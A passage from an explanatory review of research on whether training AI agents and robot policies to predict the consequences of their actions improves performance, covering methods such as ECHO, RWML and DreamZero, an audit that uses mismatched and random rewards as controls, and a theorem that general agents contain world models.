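The experiment adds both a set of actions that the expert rejected and the results of those actions. One control partly separates the two. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Zhang and colleagues labelled the expert's actions as preferred and the alternatives as rejected, without showing the model what the alternatives led to. DPO reached 53.1% in WebShop and 82.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 58.6% and 85.9% for prediction.

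So the model seems to learn something from the observed results beyond the fact that an action was not the expert's. But DPO training broke down within tens of steps, and its scores come from the best checkpoint before that. A more stable way of learning from the same preferences might have scored closer to training on observed results.

In self-reflection, the second method in the table, the model sees what the expert's action and the alternatives led to, and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. It then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action. In one example, the model explains that a $30 red shirt exceeds the shopper's $20 budget while a $15 blue shirt does not. Self-reflection helped most in tasks with many constraints, such as TravelPlanner. Explanations that the model wrote without seeing any results lowered WebShop success to 25.0%.

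Self-reflection is still imitation, with added reasons for the expert's actions. Because the model is always prompted to justify the expert's action, the method cannot reveal that an alternative was better.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the resulting models further with GRPO, an RL method that runs a model several times on the same task and reinforces the actions from runs that scored above the group's average. The table shows success rates for Llama 3.1 before and after this stage:

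| Training before GRPO | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.0% → 83.6% | 0% → 0.8% |
| Imitation | 80.5% → 93.8% | 47.3% → 80.5% |
| Prediction, then imitation | 85.9% → 97.7% | 58.6% → 91.4% |
| Self-reflection | 85.2% → 98.5% | 58.2% → 89.8% |

Prediction still gave an advantage, which was 11 points in WebShop. Without demonstrations, GRPO achieved almost nothing in WebShop, as one would expect from Patel's reply to Sutton.

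### Predicting what is already in the recording

Early experience requires new interaction, but developers could also train on the observations already in an expert's recordings, which they normally exclude from the loss. A separate team tested this in *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026). Their method, ActObs, trains a model to predict every token in a session, including the terminal's output as well as the expert's commands. It uses the same data as imitation alone and needs no extra forward passes, so the comparison between the two is close to equal.

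The data consisted of 50,000 sessions in which another language model worked at a command line, and terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then applied the same GRPO training to each. They tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. The table shows the success rate for a single attempt and the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts:

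| | 4B, one attempt | 4B, 16 attempts | 8B, one attempt | 8B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on actions | 4.5% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| After fine-tuning on actions and observations | 4.4% | 18.0% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Actions, then GRPO | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Actions and observations, then GRPO | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

Training on prediction did not help at first, and the 8B model was slightly worse with it. Scores favoured prediction only after reinforcement learning, and even then the 8B model was less reliable on a single attempt, although it solved more tasks over 16 attempts. The standard errors are about 0.5 points for one attempt and 1.3 for 16, so only the 4B model's single-attempt gain is clearly larger than the noise. Prediction also raised the 4B model's success rate from 9.7% to 13.9% on editing code in six programming languages, a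 type of task absent from its training.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues traced the later difference to a loss of knowledge during ordinary fine-tuning. At the start of training, weight changes that improved imitation also improved prediction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Within 10 to 20 steps, the similarity fell to about zero. Models trained only on actions ended up worse at predicting terminal output than before fine-tuning.

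After GRPO, the ActObs model also kept more variety than the action-only model in the later parts of its commands, such as options and file paths. In one task that no action-only model solved, it changed the launch settings of a virtual machine one at a time until a memory setting worked. Making the action-only model's choices more random did not produce the same benefit.

The order of training mattered too. A model trained first on observations and then on actions did about as well after GRPO as one trained only on actions. Early experience uses the same order but does improve on imitation, possibly because its prediction data covers actions the expert would not take and so contains information that the later imitation stage lacks.

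### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's FAIR CodeGen team used a similar principle to train a much larger model, the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025). Between general pre-training and fine-tuning, the team trained it on two large collections of actions and their results.

Meta made the first collection by running Python programs and recording more than 120 million functions. Each action is a line of code, and the observation is the value of every local variable after that line runs. For example, if x is the list [3, 1, 2], the model has to predict that the line x.sort() changes it to [1, 2, 3].

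The second collection contains 3 million sessions in which other language models tried to fix bugs in real software. The team kept failed sessions because the aim was for the model to learn how the environment behaves. The model learned to predict both the agent's commands and the environment's responses. The responses were often repetitive, so the team left half of them out of the training.

The team tested the contribution of each collection on models with 8 billion parameters:

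| Data added before fine-tuning | Predicting a function's output | Fixing real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and program runs | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, program runs and agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on program runs made the model far better at predicting what code does, but no better at fixing it. This is strong evidence that being able to predict consequences does not automatically make a model act better, at least when the predictions concern single lines of code and the task is to repair a whole program. Training on agent sessions improved bug fixing by 3.7 points, but the sessions contain actions as well as results, so some or all of the gain may come from imitating other agents.

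The finished model solved 53.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single attempt. It also showed some signs of using its predictions. In one programming contest problem, it wrote a solution, invented test inputs, predicted the results and compared them with what the program returned, although Meta had not trained it specifically to do this. But it predicted the outputs of functions more accurately when it reasoned in ordinary language (94.3%) than when it traced each line (87.7%), though reasoning in ordinary language took more than twice as many tokens.

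### Learning from the terminal during reinforcement learning

Code World Model and ActObs both learned from other models' actions. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) instead trained agents to predict the results of their own commands during GRPO training.

GRPO often has little to learn from. Suppose a model solves a certain task 5% of the time and makes 16 attempts at it. All 16 fail in 44% of cases. Every attempt then has the same score as the group's average, and GRPO learns nothing from them. Yet the terminal has returned error messages, file listings and test results throughout. ECHO adds a loss on this output:

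L_ECHO = L_GRPO + λ · L_env, with L_env = −(1/|O|) Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)

The sum covers the tokens xₜ that the terminal returned, x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before token xₜ, and |O| is the total length of the observations. The network already computes these probabilities during an ordinary GRPO update, so ECHO needs no further attempts and almost no extra computation. The researchers excluded standard warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorised within about 60 steps. They set λ to 0.05 because larger values could make training collapse.

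They trained three models on 8,770 command-line tasks, with a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. One of the three, OT-SFT, was a Qwen3-8B model that other developers had already fine-tuned on about 15,000 expert demonstrations. The four tests were 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, a separate internal set, the public set TBLite and TerminalBench-2.0:

| | Held-out tasks | Internal set | TBLite | TerminalBench-2.0 |
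|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 54.9% | 16.2% | 9.5% | 2.70% |
| Qwen3-8B, ECHO | 63.7% | 18.9% | 11.4% | 5.17% |
| OT-SFT, GRPO | 63.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% | 7.64% |
| OT-SFT, ECHO | 73.1% | 22.7% | 12.9% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 60.3% | 17.9% | 9.8% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-14B, ECHO | 65.0% | 19.8% | 15.1% | 10.79% |

ECHO had the higher single-attempt success rate in every pair. On TerminalBench-2.0, it roughly doubled the success rate of both Qwen3 models, but from a low base. Each model made five attempts at each of 89 tasks, so the 8B model went from 12 to 23 successes in 445 attempts, and the 14B model went from 23 to 48. OT-SFT gained only one success.

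### How much of an expert's help prediction replaces

In the same table, prediction replaced some or all of the benefit of demonstrations, depending on the test. With GRPO alone, the demonstrations used for OT-SFT raised success on the held-out tasks from 54.9% to 63.5%. ECHO reached 63.7% without them. It matched the full gain from demonstrations on the two internal tests, 89% of it on TBLite and half on TerminalBench-2.0.

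Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach familiarity with the terminal, such as how to inspect files and what errors look like, and strategy, such as how to divide up a task and when to stop. In their account, an agent can gain that familiarity from its own experience, but TerminalBench-2.0 requires more strategy. Demonstrations still helped when combined with prediction, since OT-SFT with ECHO did better on every test than Qwen3-8B with ECHO.

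Zhang, Makhija and colleagues ran ECHO themselves on models already trained on expert sessions and got mixed results. Their 8B model succeeded in 9.6% of single attempts after ECHO and 12.3% after GRPO, although ECHO led slightly when the model had 16 attempts. This fits OT-SFT's tiny gain on the same benchmark. Learning to predict may add less once an agent has been trained on many competent sessions.

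ECHO made the 8B agents better at finishing within the time limit, which is relevant to autonomy. On TerminalBench-2.0, the share of attempts that ran out of time fell from 19.8% to 9.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 45.2% to 24.7% for OT-SFT. With ECHO, the 14B model ran out of time slightly more often, even though it solved twice as many tasks.

### Success without better prediction, and practice without reward

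To test whether ECHO's agents had learned how terminals behave, the researchers had them predict the terminal output in 2,168 sessions run by a stronger model. On the held-out tasks, the 8B model's average loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07, which means the probability it assigned to the actual token rose from about 75% to 93% for a typical token. On the less familiar internal set, the loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32.

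GRPO alone barely changed these figures, even though it raised success on the held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%. An agent can therefore become much more capable without predicting the terminal noticeably better. The researchers attribute ECHO's further gains to better prediction, but *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) found that agents kept substantial gains even after training on mismatched observations.

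Shrivastava and colleagues also trained their best 8B ECHO model without any reward. The model practised on new tasks for another 100 steps, and they trained it only to predict the terminal's output. Its success rate rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks, from about 11%, and by 5.2 points on the internal set, but fell by 3.9 points on TBLite.

For these runs, the researchers kept only sessions in which every command had a valid format, so that the model would not learn to predict its own formatting errors. They think Python helped because its error messages often show directly what needs fixing, whereas many TBLite tasks depend on files and processes that the output doesn't show. The results are the best that each run reached, so they somewhat overstate performance. Because the model had already learned from rewards for 500 steps, the experiment shows that prediction can sometimes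 improve a competent agent, but it doesn't show that prediction can make a model competent in the first place.

### Choosing what to predict

Much of an observation is irrelevant to the next decision, so in WebShop, Zhang and colleagues had the model predict a short description of the next page. In SearchQA, they had it predict summaries of the retrieved documents because predicting the full text worked less well.

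The choice of loss can matter as much. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) combines GRPO with a prediction loss that limits the influence of noisy tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 77.9% in ALFWorld and 68.6% in WebShop with this loss, compared with 68.5% and 57.2% with the standard minus-log loss. This may explain why Patel had heard that simply training models on everything they observe does not work well.

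Other researchers select the targets automatically. *Model What Matters* (2026) trains the agent to predict only the parts of the observation that its later responses used. *EnvRL* (2026) adds the reverse task, in which the model sees two successive states and infers which action led from one to the other. It also reduces the weight of both tasks as training continues, so that reward increasingly determines what the agent learns.

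### Robots that learn video and actions together

Most large robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers start from a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot actions. A world action model, or WAM, also learns to predict future camera images. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), VLAs are stronger at following language and recognising what things are, while WAMs are stronger at physical dynamics and can learn from video without recorded actions.

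Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built a WAM called DreamZero from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. Given past images o, an instruction c and the robot's joint positions q, it produces future images and actions together:

p(o_future, a | o_past, c, q) = p(o_future | o_past, c, q) · p(a | o_past, o_future, q)

The first factor predicts a video of the task in progress. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which finds the actions that would produce this video. If the instruction is to untie a shoelace, DreamZero in effect predicts how the scene will look as the lace comes undone, and moves the arms to match. After each 1.6 seconds of movement, it replaces the predicted images with real ones so errors do not build up.

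This differs from consequence prediction as defined earlier, because the video predictor doesn't receive an action as input. It predicts what should happen when someone carries out the instruction, and it can do that without being able to predict what a wrong movement would cause.

DreamZero and the VLAs learned from the same data, which included about 500 hours of remote-controlled work with a two-armed robot. The researchers tested them in new places with new objects, and scored how much of each task the robot completed:

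| | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Best VLA with earlier robot training | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| VLAs without earlier robot training | near 0% | below 1% |

The pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, as one would expect from policies that had copied many pick-and-place demonstrations. DreamZero failed mostly because the video it predicted showed the wrong movement, which the robot then carried out accurately.

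Scaling up also helped DreamZero more than it helped the VLAs. In a shorter training run, DreamZero scored 21% on simple tasks with 5 billion parameters and 50% with 14 billion, while VLAs of both sizes scored 0%. But after further training on specific tasks, the pretrained VLAs did about as well as DreamZero at folding shirts and clearing tables.

Prediction also let DreamZero learn from video with no record of actions, which imitation cannot use. When Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of video of people performing nine new tasks, DreamZero's score on these tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video from another robot instead, it rose to 55.4%. The standard errors are between 8 and 10 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

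### Is it the prediction or the video model?

DreamZero started from a model that had learned from a vast amount of internet video, while the VLAs started from models of images and text. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the prediction objective itself contributed. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, addressed this by building several versions of one robot policy from the same video model and the same demonstrations. The main version learns to predict video during training but goes straight to actions when it runs. Two other versions also generate future video at run time, and a fourth never trains on video prediction. They tested all four in two sets of simulated tasks:

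| | RoboTwin (two arms) | LIBERO (one arm) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts video in training only | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing the prediction objective during training lowered scores by 8 points in RoboTwin and 4 in LIBERO. Generating video at run time made little difference to scores, and the slowest version that did so took 810 milliseconds per decision instead of 190. When a real robot folded towels, the version trained without video prediction succeeded 10% of the time, far less often than the others.

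This is some of the best evidence that prediction improves a policy trained on the same demonstrations. But the video predictor in the main version does not take the robot's actions as input. It learns how a scene usually develops during a successful demonstration, so the gain may come from learning how objects move rather than what different actions would cause. Prediction also didn't make up for a lack of robot experience. The best policy at towel folding was π0.5, a VLA with extensive earlier robot training.

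Other researchers have found more use for predictions at run time. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that predicts compressed future states and uses them to choose its actions. Hiding these predictions from the policy lowered its success rate on LIBERO from 97.4% to 93.1%. But the policy had learned to rely on them, so the drop does not show how well it would have done if trained without them. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) mentions Faster-WAM, whose developers found that run-time predictions matter when the surroundings change.

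Policies that predict only during training may also leave some of what they learn unused. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that the part of such a network that chooses actions makes only weak use of what the rest of the network has learned about the future. The paper's system, RelayWAM, adds layers that convert this information into a form the action part can use.

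## Whether accurate prediction causes the gains

A model trained to predict observations may also start to reason differently before it answers, make fewer formatting mistakes or try a wider range of actions, and any of these could make it a better agent. Suppose the booking agent learns to predict the website's responses and then books more flights. It may now foresee the error message it would get for entering 31 February, or it may issue fewer click commands that the browser can't carry out. Comparing the agent before and after training doesn't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers have to train a second agent in the same way on incorrect observations and compare the two.

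### Rewarding a model for its predictions

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, made prediction a reinforcement learning task of its own. Their method, RWML, first lets the model act in the environment, and splits the recordings into single steps. In training, the model reads the history and the next action, reasons in words, and writes the observation it expects. An embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, compares this prediction with the real observation:

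r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ′), E(s′)) < 0.2, and otherwise r = 0

Here ŝ′ is the predicted observation, s′ the real one, and E the embedding model. The threshold of 0.2 is for ALFWorld. GRPO then reinforces the predictions that scored above the average for the same step. The method uses no expert data and no reward for completing tasks.

Yu and colleagues tested RWML on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B, and on τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated shop, phone and airline customers, with Qwen3-8B:

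| | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Word-for-word prediction | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| RL on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| RWML, then RL on task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| Imitation of experts | 82.5% | 43.7% |

RWML raised success by 19.6 percentage points in ALFWorld and 6.9 in τ²-Bench. When ordinary RL followed RWML, scores were 6.9 and 5.7 points higher than without it. The comparison with imitation is less fair, because the imitating agents had no RL afterwards.

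The predictions improved a great deal. Human annotators, who did not know which model had written each prediction, accepted 11% of the ALFWorld predictions made before training and 67% of those made after. But the agents also made fewer basic mistakes. In τ²-Bench, the share of tool calls with invented names or wrong arguments fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

The third row of the table shows how much the training method matters. These models learned from the same real observations as RWML, but had to reproduce them word for word without reasoning first. In ALFWorld, they scored almost 30 points below RWML and 10 points below the untrained model. Another version kept the reasoning but used a language model to grade the predictions. It reached only 3.6%, partly because the grader gave full marks to uninformative predictions, such as that the next observation would describe the contents of the countertop.

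Yu and colleagues included the format-only reward to check for side effects of training. The control run used the same data and amount of training, but rewarded any well-formed answer. Because it barely helped, they concluded that the gains came from learning about the environment. This control is weaker than it looks because once a model formats every answer correctly, all its scores are the same and GRPO provides no learning signal. The format-only model may therefore have had very little effective training.

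### Wrong observations and coin flips

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, an audit by Xinyu Che, Hang Yan and colleagues from September 2026, uses stronger controls. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with RWML's method on 20,000 steps that another model had recorded in ALFWorld. They compared four conditions:

- No training.
- True targets: the model earns a reward if its prediction resembles the real next observation.
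- Mismatched targets: the reward works the same way, but the target is a real observation from a different step in the data.
- Coin flips: every answer has a 50% chance of a reward, whatever it contains.

With mismatched targets, the booking agent might have to predict the page that appears after it enters 31 February, but earn a reward only if its prediction resembles a seat map from another session. It could still learn what the site's pages generally look like, but not what its own actions do. If coin flips decided the reward, the reward would not carry even general information about the pages.

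None of the conditions trained the model to choose actions. Afterwards, each model made 64 attempts at every test task, and a separate language model judged its predictions for 1,200 new steps. These are the results when the prompt listed the permitted actions:

| | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 64 (pass@64) | Failed actions | Steps spent repeating a cycle |
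|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% | 63.28% | 24.69% |
| True targets | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% | 19.35% | 3.26% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% | 14.27% | 2.13% |
| Coin flips | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% | 19.50% | 1.92% |

The model trained with mismatched targets predicted much worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. On single attempts, mismatched targets produced 89% of the gain that true targets produced, and coin flips produced 73%. Most of RWML's benefit in this setting therefore did not require accurate predictions.

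When the prompt described the action format but did not list the permitted actions, true targets did worst of the three trained conditions in ALFWorld. Che and colleagues also ran this version in ScienceWorld, which offers no such list:

| | ALFWorld, one attempt | ALFWorld, 64 attempts | ScienceWorld, correct predictions | ScienceWorld, one attempt | ScienceWorld, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
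| No training | 0.02% | 1.09% | 36.67% | 0.73% | 9.50% |
| True targets | 8.95% | 52.92% | 71.67% | 1.65% | 11.50% |
| Mismatched targets | 14.52% | 70.80% | 10.08% | 1.14% | 14.50% |
| Coin flips | 14.34% | 74.09% | 33.92% | 1.25% | 16.00% |

In ScienceWorld, the model trained on true targets predicted far better and succeeded slightly more often on single attempts, but it solved the fewest tasks of the trained models over 64 attempts. The test had 200 tasks, so the last column corresponds to 19, 23, 29 and 32 solved tasks. All four models failed so often that we can learn little from this environment about how much good predictions help a competent agent.

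Results were similar with distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's word probabilities. The teacher had seen either the true next observation or a mismatched one. In ALFWorld with listed actions, the student whose teacher saw true observations predicted correctly in 59.10% of cases, compared with 43.80% for the student whose teacher saw mismatched ones. Their success rates on single attempts were much closer, at 29.29% and 26.69%. Over 64 attempts, the second student did slightly better, with 75.55% against 72.99%.

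Che and colleagues write all these differences with a per cent sign, but some are percentage points and others are relative changes. They report that mismatched targets lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3 to 61.6 percentage points, with the smallest drop from distillation and the largest from ScienceWorld. The 14.3% gain on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks with screenshots, is relative. Coin-flip training there raised the share of tasks solved in 64 attempts from 34.83% to 39.80%, or about 5 percentage points. That is 80 of 201 tasks instead of 70, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19 extra tasks. Che and colleagues did not train a model with true or mismatched targets on these tasks.

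### What the training changed

Fewer failed actions and less repetition probably explain much of the improvement. The untrained model spent most of its steps on actions that ALFWorld could not carry out, and a quarter of its steps repeating a cycle. Every form of training, including training on coin flips, reduced both problems.

The models' reasoning also changed. With listed actions, the untrained model considered two or more alternatives in 7.7% of sampled steps. This rose to 12.3% after training on true targets, 9.7% on mismatched targets and 12.7% on coin flips. The share of steps in which a model proposed an action and then abandoned it rose from 6.0% to between 9.3% and 11.7%. These figures are rough, since each comes from 300 steps that another language model labelled, and a review confirmed only 40 of 60 labels for abandoned actions.

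In one episode, a model with mismatched targets had to heat an apple. It wrote that the microwave would not work because there was no apple inside, considered the stove, and then tried the microwave anyway, which heated the apple and allowed the model to complete the task. Its prediction was wrong, but it had still considered the right action and tested it.

Che and colleagues also compared the models at 710 fixed points in ALFWorld. Without reasoning, the trained and untrained models preferred similar actions. After reasoning, the models trained on true targets, mismatched targets and coin flips chose similar actions to one another, but different ones from the untrained model. The training therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing how the models reasoned, even though they had learned very different things about what their actions would do.

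### What shuffled scores add

Correct content still helped. Che and colleagues repeated the training but shuffled the scores among the predictions for the same step, so that a prediction could receive another's score. With true targets, this lowered success on single attempts by 8.87 points, to 28.43%. Rewarding the right predictions thus accounts for about a third of the gain from true targets. With mismatched targets, shuffling lowered success by 2.82 points, to 31.72%.

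A shuffled score, like a coin flip, is unrelated to the quality of a prediction, so the audit contains three uninformative rewards. They led to success rates of 28.4%, 30.4% and 31.7%. This 3.3-point spread is larger than the 2.75-point gap between true and mismatched targets, so that gap could easily be due to chance. Over 64 attempts, the three rewards reached 71.5%, 75.6% and 87.2%. Only coin flips, at 87.2%, beat true targets, so random rewards do not reliably help an agent solve a wider range of tasks than true targets do.

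Shuffling the scores also casts doubt on the idea that accurate predictions harm agents that have no list of actions. With shuffled scores, agents trained with true targets still succeeded less often than those trained with mismatched ones (6.20% against 11.17%). After shuffling, neither reward favoured accurate predictions, so accuracy can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is how often each kind of target produced both high and low scores in the same group, which determines how much GRPO changes the model.

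Che and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the test tasks, without repeating the training. This is a particular problem for random rewards, since a new series of coin flips would produce a different model.

### How far the result extends

All the audited models are 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family that is unusually responsive to meaningless rewards. The best-known evidence is from *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, as summarised in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points. This was 74% of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards, about the same share as the coin flips gave in ALFWorld. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on newer problems from the 2025 AIME competition.

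Researchers disagree about why random rewards can improve Qwen. Some suspect that it had seen the problems before, because it could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld are also older than Qwen2.5, so it may have seen them in training too. Others think that stronger models can generally gain from random rewards, because some models outside the Qwen family have also improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help.

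A third explanation is clipping, the limit that GRPO places on how much an update can raise the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to about 0.12, while a word with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1 without reaching the limit. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. Clipping is very unlikely to explain the audit, because Che and colleagues made only one update from each batch of answers, and clipping has an effect only after the probabilities have begun to change. But their training included a small bonus for varied output in all three conditions, which might have led the models to consider more actions. Running the coin flips without this bonus would be a simple way to test this.

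The audit may also have been a weak test of accurate prediction in ALFWorld. True targets raised the share of correct predictions by only 11 points, and coin flips raised it by 7. Yu and colleagues' annotators found a 56-point increase, although they applied a different standard. So the audit shows that an agent can improve while its predictions get worse, but it provides less evidence about the effect of making predictions much more accurate.

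Nobody has yet run the mismatched-target test on Early Experience or ECHO, and there are reasons to expect a different result. Their baselines learn from experts or task rewards, so they already learn to write valid actions, which accounted for much of the audited models' gains. Both methods also train directly on the observed text, without having the model reason about it first. When Yu and colleagues trained agents this way without experts or rewards, the agents got worse, so practice at prediction does not help by itself.

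### Later studies that change what a model predicts

The audit appears to have had no direct reply, but two studies from October 2026 vary the content of the extra training. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) taught language models to find the best move in chess. Every model trained on 100,000 positions with their best moves, and some also trained on 200,000 examples of another task: manipulating the text of the board, answering questions such as how many pieces each side has, or predicting the board after a move and naming legal moves.

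Predicting boards and legal moves helped most. With boards drawn as a grid of characters, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 20.6% to 22.6%. Training on 200,000 more examples of best moves raised it slightly less, to 22.2%. Olmo 3 also improved, from 17.6% to 19.9%. The text and piece-counting tasks used the same amount of data but helped less, and less consistently, so the content of the training mattered, not just the amount. But both legal moves and consequences contributed to the gain, and Kim and colleagues did not train any model on wrong boards.

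The other study, *Model What Matters*, trains an agent to predict only selected parts of an observation. On search-based questions that require several steps, Qwen3-1.7B answered 18.88% correctly after GRPO alone, 17.71% after GRPO with ECHO's prediction of whole observations, and 22.06% after GRPO with prediction of only the selected parts. This suggests that the gains depend on which text the model predicts, not only on practice at prediction. However, more than half of the method's advantage over ECHO comes from just 125 questions, of which it answered 31 correctly and ECHO 19. The researchers also did not compare their selection with a random one of the same size.

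### The Rubik's cube experiments

The best evidence that accurate knowledge of consequences matters comes from much simpler models. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch to solve Rubik's cubes with two or three squares per edge. A network receives the scrambled cube's state once and then outputs a series of moves. It doesn't receive the new state after each move, so it has to track the changes internally.

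Some networks learned only to copy the moves of optimal solutions. Others also learned to predict the colour of every square after each move, either beforehand on random moves or at the same time on the solutions. Gupta and colleagues counted a cube as solved if the network needed at most three moves more than the shortest solution. These are the results for the larger cube, averaged over five training runs:

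| | Half of the data | All of the data | Half of the data, then GRPO on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.71% | 15.03% | 16.92% |
| Colours first, then moves | 23.50% | 24.20% | 27.94% |
| Colours and moves together | 25.69% | 26.78% | 29.55% |

Predicting colours helped much more than doubling the number of solutions, and it roughly doubled the later gain from GRPO. The side effects found in the audit can't easily explain this, because these networks write no reasoning and choose from only a few moves.

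For each cube size, the researchers then trained 41 networks that differed only in how much they had practised predicting colours. They measured how accurately a linear function could read the colours from each network's internal activity, and compared this accuracy with the network's later gain from GRPO. The correlation was 0.80 for the small cube and 0.35 for the large one. Leaving out the seven networks with the lowest accuracy raised it to 0.94 and 0.84. The researchers argue that these networks are special cases, since some solved almost no cubes and so left GRPO with nothing to reward, but the higher correlations depend on excluding them.

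The networks also used this information to choose moves. Gupta and colleagues replaced a network's internal record of the cube with one of a different cube, then checked whether the network's next move suited the different cube. It did so more often in networks that had learned to predict colours.

More practice at predicting colours also means more training overall, which could produce part of the correlation. A test with a fixed amount of data partly rules this out. After five passes through the data, networks did best when an eighth of it was for predicting colours and the rest was solutions, and they did better than networks trained on solutions alone. But this study, too, lacks a group that learned from wrong colours.

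The cube results and the audit are compatible. A cube solver commits to a series of moves without seeing any results, so it cannot do well unless it predicts their effects accurately. In ALFWorld, the agent sees the result of every action and most mistakes waste only a step, so an agent that tries more things and repeats itself less can succeed even with poor predictions. Accurate predictions should therefore matter most when feedback comes late or an action can't be undone.

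### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment should start with an agent that already writes valid actions, so that better formatting can't produce much of the gain. Researchers would then give copies of this agent the same extra training on the same states and actions, with three different targets:

- The observation that really followed the action.
- The observation that followed a different action in the same state.
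- An observation from an unrelated state.

The target from a different action is the most informative of these. On the booking site, the agent would learn that entering 31 February leads to a list of flights, which is actually the result of entering 14 March. The page would have the right style and fit the situation, so the only error would be in what the action does. Early Experience already records the results of several actions from each state, so researchers could run this test by swapping results within its existing data. For ECHO, they could save copies of the terminal and run other commands from the same point.

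All the copies would then go through the same imitation or reinforcement learning. The experiment should include at least two model families and several training runs per condition, because uninformative rewards alone led to 3-point differences in the audit. In some runs, researchers should swap only a quarter or half of the results. If agents benefit from knowing what their actions do, success should fall steadily as the share of swapped results rises, and most sharply on tasks with irreversible steps, such as purchases in WebShop. If predictions get worse and success stays the same, the benefit comes from the side effects of training.

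## World models in agents that were never trained to predict

An agent that learns only from rewards is not directly trained to predict observations, but it may still have to learn what its actions do to choose well between them. If so, training for goals also teaches it to predict consequences, and a separate prediction objective would mainly speed up that learning. The evidence is a mathematical proof about very general agents and studies of the internals of small networks.

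### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of long goals. Their method is to offer the agent choices. Suppose the "Search" button on the booking site returns a list of flights with probability 0.7 and a timeout message otherwise. The agent may pursue either of two goals:

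- Click "Help" first, then get a list of flights in at most *k* of ten searches.
- Click "Home" first, then get a list of flights in more than *k* of ten searches.

The first click doesn't affect the searches and only reveals which goal the agent has chosen. If *k* is 6, the "Help" goal has a 35% chance of success and the "Home" goal 65%, so a perfect agent clicks "Home". If *k* is 7, the "Help" goal has a 62% chance, so the agent clicks "Help". A switch at 7 out of 10 implies a probability of about 0.7, although nobody asked the agent for a prediction. Repeating this for every state, action and possible result recovers the whole transition function.

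A less reliable agent may pick the worse goal when the two chances are close. An agent that has to succeed only half as often as a perfect one could switch at 6, 7 or 8. More searches would narrow this range as a share of the total.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. There are at least two actions, and the agent sees the full state.
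- The agent receives a goal as an input, and always takes the same action given the same goal and history.
- For every goal that consists of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. Here *n* is the goal's depth and δ is the agent's failure rate. A goal may also offer a choice between several such sequences.

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then for any *n* above 1

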